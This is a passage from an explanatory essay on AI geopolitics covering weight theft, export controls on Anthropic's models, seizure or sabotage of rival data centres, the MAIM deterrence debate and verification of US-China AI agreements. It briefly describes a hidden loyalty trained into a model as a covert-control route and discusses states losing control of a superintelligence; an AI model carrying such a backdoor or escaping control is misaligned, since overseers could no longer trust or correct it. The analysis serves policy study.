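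This also explains the apparent conflict between the NSA's warning and the calmer statement it issued with other agencies. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said that one statement was about whether well-implemented encryption is safe today, and the other was about whether data stolen today will stay unreadable. ITPro also cites an estimate that only 27 per cent of companies will have the necessary protection in time.

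The NSA urged operators to upgrade but did not publish the weaknesses, which is sensible if the new methods prove secure. But the agency also intercepts foreign communications, and it now knows of flaws that may affect systems outside the United States. There is no public evidence that it has exploited them. Chinese officials would still have reason to worry about American companies privately giving such discoveries to an American spy agency, just as Americans would if the companies were Chinese.

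### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required American companies to get a licence before sending the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models to most of the world. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations and made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it, so the controls on weights never took practical effect.

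The threshold would have become outdated in any case. A company could have freely exported a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. Ord calculates that such a model could perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ if its users spent 10,000 times as much compute on each answer.

For the next year, Washington concentrated on chips. Then, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

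The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by switching off both models for everyone, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Two weeks later Lutnick let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

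Export controls can't stop theft directly, because thieves don't apply for licences. They can limit which foreign data centres hold copies of a model, which leaves fewer places to steal from, and they can let officials demand better security in return for a licence. The June order did neither for long, and it also cut off honest customers.

American controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model. Beijing could, using export rules like those it imposed in 2020 on recommendation algorithms such as the one behind TikTok. But it let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3, even though China's spy chief warned in the same season that AI was making it easier to attack the country's infrastructure.

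## Seizing or sabotaging a rival's project

Theft leaves the owner's programme running. A state that wants its rival's chips has to seize them, and a state that fears what the programme will produce may prefer to wreck it. Seizure can mean taking the machines, taking the people or secretly taking control of a running system, and a state that manages one may fail at the others.

### Taking the machines

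An invading army can seize a data centre, but the host country's government can do so far more easily because it already controls the land, the police and the power lines.

The Gulf is a good test case because American companies plan to use frontier data centres there. In May 2025 the leaders of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of it but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. If each H100 and its share of the network use about 1.5 kilowatts, 5 gigawatts could run about 3.3 million H100s. China probably had 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over half as many, so the complex would be well worth seizing if it is finished.

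The Emirati government has good reasons not to expropriate an American data centre. It spent years persuading Washington to sell it the best chips, and a seizure would end those sales. A host government can also seize only part of what it needs. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of them. A government that took over an American data centre would similarly depend on American companies for spare parts and software. It might do better to leave the owners in place and demand a share of the computing time.

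A state that seizes a rival's machines may still not get the model. Operators can encrypt the weights on disk and keep the key in another country. Chips need the decrypted weights in memory while they run the model, but that memory empties when the power goes off. A captor who arrives after a power cut may therefore find working chips but only encrypted weights. If the operators keep a copy of the key on site, they can delete it with a few seconds' warning, because it is only a few dozen bytes long. Overwriting terabytes of weights would take much longer.

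A takeover that keeps the power on is more dangerous for the owner, because technicians working for the host government could enter while the chips still held the decrypted weights. Commercial confidential computing would not stop them, because it doesn't protect against someone who can open the machine.

An invader who seized Taiwan's chip plants would get no frontier models and would struggle to make chips, because the plants need foreign machines, chemicals and software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate. ASML can reportedly disable its chip-printing machines there remotely.

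China could still gain from stopping TSMC's plants in Taiwan. American companies rely on TSMC for nearly all their AI chips, whereas Huawei increasingly relies on Chinese factories. The United States would keep its present advantage in compute, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. But China could keep adding chips while American companies added far fewer. This would be sabotage, since China would get nothing usable from the plants. Chinese industries would also lose the many ordinary chips they buy from Taiwan, and China would gain less as TSMC makes more of its advanced chips in Arizona. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

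### Taking the people, or the running system

On 22 October 1946, Soviet troops in eastern Germany rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists and sent them to the Soviet Union, many with their families. The rocket engineers among them helped to reproduce the German V-2 missile. But Soviet managers didn't trust them with the most sensitive later work, so the Soviet Union gained little from them beyond what they already knew. Most were sent home in the 1950s.

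Capturing the staff of a Gulf data centre would yield little research knowledge, because the people who design frontier models mostly work elsewhere. The captor would still need the technicians, because a large cluster develops faults every few hours and soon becomes much less useful without repairs.

TSMC's staff in Taiwan may be worth more to an invader than its buildings, because making advanced chips depends on thousands of engineers who each know part of the process. An invader could stop them from leaving and order them to work, but unwilling engineers can work slowly or make deliberate mistakes that look accidental.

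Covert control leaves the owner's machines and staff in place. In the Gulf, a contractor working for the host government could attach a device to a server and use it to issue commands, though the owner might notice the extra traffic. A hidden loyalty trained into the model would be more useful because it would be present wherever the owner ran the model. At a chip plant, an agent could try to alter the chips. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a tiny addition to a processor could give an attacker hidden control of it. Someone who managed this at TSMC could reach data centres across the United States, but would need to interfere months before the chips arrived there. No such attack on an AI chip has been publicly confirmed.

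### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran damaged data centres in the Gulf in 2026 but captured none. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, drones hit two facilities in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third AWS facility. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) quotes AWS's confirmation.

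Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment.

AWS divides its UAE operation into three separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, but Iranian drones knocked out two. Fire and the water used to fight it damaged the buildings. More than six months later, one facility in the UAE and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers had lost data permanently. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main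 data hub in Bahrain* (2026), the Revolutionary Guard also claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, but that is only Iran's account.

These were ordinary cloud facilities. Frontier AI centres are larger and therefore easier to hit, and each gigawatt costs at least $50 billion. An attack that ruined 1 per cent of a one-gigawatt centre could cause about $500 million in damage. A developer with a copy of its weights in another country would keep its model but might lose the use of its chips for months. Emirati officials have discussed putting data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them.

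Iran was already at war when it attacked data centres, and it was not competing to build a frontier model. The strikes are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but not that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument that states would attack each other's AI projects comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In March 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four steps:

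1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. If the rival controlled it, the rival could dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control of it, the AI itself could be the danger.
2. Other states can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it.
4. Because everyone knows this, the threat deters states from trying to dominate through AI.

An attacker could begin with something less severe than missiles. The proposal includes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions that gives the rival chances to back down. The last column of the table is a rough guide.

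| Step | Example | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading messages, recruiting staff | None directly, but the attacker learns whether to go further |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run so that it seems to fail by itself | Hours to weeks of lost work |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's power or cooling | No computing until engineers repair it |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power stations | Months of lost computing at each site |
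| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | Pressure on the rival government, and a risk of war |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't think this arrangement would stay stable by itself. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections. They also want states to avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The proposal is partly a prediction of what states will do and partly advice on keeping their projects vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the proposal doesn't clearly separate the two.

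### Would a rival's superintelligence threaten survival?

Wildeford and Delaney (April 2025) doubt that superintelligence would let one state dominate the world, because the leader might never be far ahead and a rival could steal its model. They add that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back after any attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands.

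Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these and other critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help, could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The leading companies are planning for this, and Hendrycks and Khoja say governments can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

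Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, was not persuaded. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant discovery has to be tested, and a new weapon has to be manufactured, so no single moment would give one state control over the others. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a government may attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to dominate it. That fear is enough for the first premise to hold, though Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing had it in February 2026.

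A state might also reassure its rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss such assurances, saying they would not comfort Russia. Patell and Guest reply in effect that the assurances don't have to be perfect. For example, Chinese leaders might see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a state overwhelming power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy their government. If each estimate assumes that the previous condition is met, the combined risk is 12.5 per cent. Cutting the last estimate to 20 per cent would reduce the combined risk to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to prevent an attack.

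Patell and Guest identify two problems with promises of this kind. The consequences that deter a state from breaking a promise today may no longer deter it once AI has made it much richer and stronger. The people in power may also change, or change their minds. The United States could make some promises more credible by making itself less able to threaten others, but Patell and Guest admit that the most effective methods depend on speculative technology.

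Reassurance also doesn't address the other half of the first premise, the risk that a state loses control of its superintelligence. If that happened, the state's promise not to use it as a weapon would be worthless, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even its allies would have reason to worry.

### Could rivals see it coming in time?

To make a threat, a state has to say what would trigger it and then notice when that happens. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the most detailed case that states can't do this reliably. MIRI is a Californian group whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that broke it. The paper therefore doesn't object to threatening data centres, only to relying on threats that come so late.

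Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that a state could approach this line in small steps. If AI did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research in March and 65 per cent in April, a foreign government would find it hard to explain why the increase justified an attack. Developers often can't predict what their next model will do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. MIRI also worries that fully automated research could advance too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

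Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a red line can be useful without being precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, and no rival has seemed eager to test it. States could start with vague warnings about AI and make them more precise through talks.

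The reply is convincing about vague threats but less so about detection. A government can see a cyberattack's effects on its own power grid, but a recursion would take place inside a rival's computers, where it is harder to observe. Inspections would help, and the proposal's supporters say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage could take the place of inspections at first. This would be difficult for intelligence services that were surprised by DeepSeek even though the company published its work.

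MIRI would put the red line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Both are easier to observe than automated research. But a state enforcing such a line would also stop a lot of harmless work, and rivals would have to give up useful AI long before anyone knew whether the dangerous kind was possible.

### Could they disable it?

Hendrycks and Khoja say frontier AI is currently easy to disrupt. It needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against disruption would take time and money that a laboratory could otherwise spend on research.

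Covert sabotage would probably cause only a delay. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they save one every hour, an attack that crashes the run sets them back about an hour, plus the time for repairs. An attack that subtly damages the model can set them back further, because if they take two weeks to notice, they may have to return to a copy from two weeks earlier. But MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during its main training, so a sudden decline would expose the sabotage.

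MIRI also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites with different owners and equipment, and operators who noticed an attack could stop it from spreading by turning off the power. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects secretly, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. A few games can't predict a real conflict, but this pattern appeared in more than one exercise.

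The damage from physical attacks lasts longer, as the AWS facilities show, but an attacker would have to hit far more facilities. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The attacker might not need to hit them all if a few held most of the compute, or if it could cut the supply of chips from Taiwan, though that would stop only future chips.

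An attack could also lead a rival to continue its project in secret. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium, though historians disagree about how much the reactor would have helped Iraq build a bomb. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI projects to become harder to attack as developers learn to spread training over many sites. Developers may also need fewer chips as their methods improve. Eventually, destroying any single building might not matter, and bombing would not erase what researchers already know.

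The September reply relies on today's giant data centres and doesn't say what states should threaten once these are no longer necessary. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal suggests that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated so that each could still disable the other's. A government would then have to leave its most valuable project exposed and trust the arrangement to prevent an attack. It might do so if it feared a hidden race more than an attack.

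Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. Repeated attacks would slow it down, force its owner to spend on defence, and show how seriously other states took the danger. A state that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would confirm those states' suspicions. This argument makes the third premise easier to accept but weakens the fourth, because a state that expects only a delay has less reason to give up.

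### Would the threat deter?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, objected to the last step. They argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed.

A short calculation shows when this is right. Let p be the chance that the project survives sabotage, V the value of success, and K the penalty for failure beyond the loss of the project. If stopping is worth 0, continuing pays when

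pV > (1 − p)K.

If sabotage destroys only the project, the penalty for failure (K) is close to 0, and a state that cares only about average results continues however small its chance of success (p). To deter it, the other side must make K larger than pV/(1 − p), where V is the value the state places on success. K has to exceed a quarter of V if the chance of success is 20 per cent, and all of V if it is 50 per cent. If leaders think success would bring permanent world dominance, hardly any penalty short of war would be large enough. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without using a formula, but adds that leaders who dislike risk might still stop if they thought failure was almost certain.

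A state that threatened war would face a threat in return. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China might therefore hesitate to sabotage an American project even if it could. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American warning to show that vague threats work. But if vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks, they may also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

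The reply to fears of retaliation is that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state strikes only after its enemy has attacked, whereas under MAIM it acts before the rival succeeds and so doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. It can also act secretly. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that sabotage would be self-defence because a bid for total dominance is the aggression.

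The comparison with Iran is much weaker for the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The self-defence argument also depends on the other side accepting it, and Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently see AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the danger.

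Mazarr worries mainly that a standing threat would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other obsessively for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could set off an attack. A state might also speed up its project in the hope of becoming too strong to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. The fear probably would exist anyway, but an announced policy of attacking certain projects could still make it worse.

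Mazarr proposes that the two states formally promise not to attack each other's AI development and make their own projects harder to attack by hiding, dispersing and defending them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient American AI industry. Under MAIM, much of this hardening would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr's advice should calm leaders who mainly fear a surprise attack, but hiding and dispersing projects could further alarm those who mainly fear that the rival will suddenly pull ahead.

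### Would states go to war over an AI project?

Researchers disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, who think an attack is unlikely, at the other. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would push a state towards war or hold it back.

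In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the programme. And the two leading AI states both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless.

History offers some support for the view that a state might not attack a rival's AI project. In 1963, John F. Kennedy's administration sounded out the Soviet Union about action against China's nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet leaders showed no interest, and the United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet and an atomic bomb was a far more familiar danger than superintelligence is now. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

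But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why states might fight. Some states have started wars because they feared a rival's growing power. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's government risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk over AI if it could see that its rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves. That evidence would remove the first reason for doubt but not the other two.

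For these reasons, a planned attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is unlikely for now. Covert sabotage is more plausible because a state can deny it and stop at any point. A crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, could still lead to attacks on data centres, as the war with Iran did.

### How theft and sabotage affect each other

A state that can steal its rival's results has less reason to destroy the project. Wildeford and Delaney think theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. The commenter who defended MAIM called stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between states. A spy inside a laboratory also has a reason not to damage anything, since sabotage could lead to an investigation that ends the spying.

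A state that fears being left behind has more reason to attack if it can't steal its rivals' models. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing those rivals' best models. If so, security measures that prevent theft could make an attack more likely. A laboratory on an isolated network would be harder to steal from, but also harder to observe or quietly sabotage, which might leave a frightened rival with only more violent options.

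This is an argument and not a finding. No state is known to have stolen a frontier model or attacked an AI project to stop it from succeeding, so there are no cases with which to test it. There are also good reasons to think that theft might not keep the peace:

- A stolen model doesn't come with chips, so a thief with far fewer of them could soon fall behind again and be as frightened as before.
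- The stolen files might reveal that the rival is closer to superintelligence than the thief had thought.
- The victim may retaliate, as the American president does in *AI 2027*.
- Theft gives a second state a dangerous system to control. It does nothing for a government whose main fear is that someone will lose control of one.

Leaving weights easy to steal would therefore be a poor way to reassure a rival. The rival might steal them and still not feel reassured, and criminals or a third state could steal them too. A government worried about the rival's reaction could instead protect its weights and offer some evidence of what its project is doing.

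## Verifying an agreement without exposing the systems

A state that lets a rival inspect its AI project can prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the inspectors may learn how to copy the project or where to bomb it. If the state keeps inspectors out, the rival has to guess whether it is complying and may assume the worst.

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this dilemma is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Distrust alone shouldn't stop them, because a state can give the other side enough access to see that it isn't arming. But access that is good enough to catch cheating often weakens the state that grants it.

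### Enough monitoring, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. An agreement lasts only if the risk of being caught deters the first state from cheating. What the monitoring state learns must also not give it such an advantage that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

If future gains count as much as present ones, the first requirement is

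[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheating state loses if the agreement ends, G is what new weapons are worth to it compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to arm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The monitoring state must then catch at least 62.5 per cent of unfinished attempts. Suppose also that this state values the agreement at 10 and could gain 20τ by exploiting what its inspectors see. Once τ passes 0.5, it gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. With these numbers, no level of monitoring satisfies both states. The table shows two changes that would make an agreement possible.

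| Case | Least detection needed | Most detection that is safe | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 62.5% | 50% | No |
| Inspectors learn half as much of use | 62.5% | 100% | Yes |
| New weapons are worth 30, not 40 | 37.5% | 50% | Yes |

In Coe and Vaynman's full model, if monitoring gave away nothing useful, the states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gains no more than it could have gained by arming openly without a deal. The last row matches their point that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on the lower limit changes the balance of power more.

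In the model, everyone learns immediately when secret arming succeeds. This assumption is too optimistic for AI, because a state could keep a finished system secret for months.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. In that period the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. These cases show that the conflict between verification and secrecy can block agreements, but not how often it has been the decisive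 obstacle.

### Why AI is a hard case

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a merchant ship. A big data centre is as visible as a warship, but outsiders can't see what its chips are computing. Vaynman and Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states don't want to give up a technology's valuable civilian uses to limit its military ones.

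Inspectors at an AI site might also overhear a new training method, which they could take home in their heads.

The risk that inspections will expose secrets depends partly on who owns the site. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections expose less in a country with a free press, at sites owned by civilian firms, than in a closed state whose army runs the facilities. China would therefore probably lose more by opening its sites than the United States would. But some American commercial data centres do military work, so they hold secrets too. If either government moved frontier AI into a national project, inspections would become harder to accept.

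### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that states could probably verify many AI agreements, even at short notice, given enough political will and access. However, the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first, and they suggested that physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology. This worsens the dilemma in the near term, because the methods that are ready tend to expose the most.

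| Measure | What it would prove | What it exposes | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chip inventory, with inspectors and cameras | Declared chips exist and stay put | Size, location and layout of sites | At once, given access |
| Chips that report their location | The same, without visits | Perhaps only a rough location | After work on tamper protection |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | The groups can't easily train one large model together | Layout, but no code | Minor changes to existing technology |
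| Rerunning samples of declared work | The chips did what the owner declared | Code and data, unless the machines are secure | After the states build a data centre both trust |
| Secure processor beside each chip | The chip's memory matches the declared work | Very little, if it works | Under two years for one version |
| Sealed tests of a model | How the real model performs | Test results, but not weights | Basic versions soon |
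| Protected whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever insiders know | Possibly anything | No new technology needed |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of where chips are, but only three include rerunning declared work. A register can't prove that a state has declared all its chips, so its rival would still have to look for hidden sites. But if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need that search only when the agreement began.

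A chip can report its location by answering signed messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That might show which country the chip is in without revealing its position precisely enough to target it with a missile. But a state that extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

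Scher and Thiergart find limits on data links especially promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. At 10 megabits per second, the outside link could carry about 200,000 words a second, which is plenty for answering questions. But a terabyte of training updates would take about nine days to send, and a large training run normally needs thousands of such exchanges. The same limit would slow a thief copying the weights, so it improves both transparency and security. But developers are learning to train with less communication, and each group could still generate answers for training a model elsewhere.

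A chip owner could keep a register of what its chips have computed and let the other side check it by rerunning samples. The inspectors only have to verify enough of the work that the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If a forbidden run would need 50 million, the inspectors have to verify a little over 166 million, or about 77 per cent. The samples would have to be rerun in a shared data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" because both states would have to believe that it leaked nothing.

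A secure processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they match. Its casing could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The estimate of under two years covers designing and testing one version, which engineers could then fit to existing chips. Persuading a government to install it might take longer, because neither the American nor the Chinese government would want a device that reads its chips' memory unless its own engineers had checked every part for a back door.

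Sealed tests would use confidential computing to run only code that both sides had approved, so that the inspectors never saw the weights and the developer never saw the test questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could keep these tests secure against a determined state. Tests of AI models are also still unreliable, so even if a state submitted the right model, its rival could misjudge the model's capabilities.

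Whistleblowers might reveal a hidden project that none of these devices would find. Wasil and colleagues propose offering them rewards, legal protection and anonymous channels. They also propose regular in-person interviews, in case the state stops its staff from making contact. But an interviewer could use the meeting to recruit a spy.

As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off chips whose work nobody can check safely and monitoring them to make sure they stay off. Inspectors would learn nothing about the owner's models, but the owner would lose the use of very expensive machines.

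### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not publicly agreed to limit or inspect each other's AI programmes. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the first two meetings together produced agreements on trade, investment and better communication about AI risks, but it doesn't say how much of the AI part was agreed in May.

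China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the Washington summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue".

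The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is harmless while the governments are only talking, but a treaty limiting "super intelligence" would need a definition both accepted.

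The White House announced the incident channel without specifying when it would start, which incidents would trigger it or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The channel poses a small version of the verification dilemma, because a government that warns its rival about a runaway AI agent also reveals something about what its own systems can do. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

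On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could help later inspectors, but the exchange would not require either side to let the other test its models. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, a move Beijing opposed.

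After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but the report mentions no military rule. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

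TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because inspectors would have to examine the software commanders use to give orders. A state would be very reluctant to show that software to a rival, and its army could change it after the inspectors left.

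BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than either government's account. It says that the leaders agreed to establish basic safety rules, but not what those rules are. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

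The two sides scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Would partial checks be enough?

A state could gain a great deal by cheating on an AI agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state needs closer monitoring if it can arm quickly and if success would greatly change the balance of power. Both might be true of a state that secretly built superintelligence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thought September's limited results might already be near the most the relationship could support.

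The technology is also unproven. Scher and Thiergart judged most verification methods unready, even though they worked at MIRI, which wants an international halt to frontier AI and so has reason to hope that verification works. Wasil and colleagues add that nobody has yet established how well some chip-based methods work in practice. If a state stopped its own project because it trusted a device that its rival had learned to fool, it would be worse off than if it had never signed the agreement.

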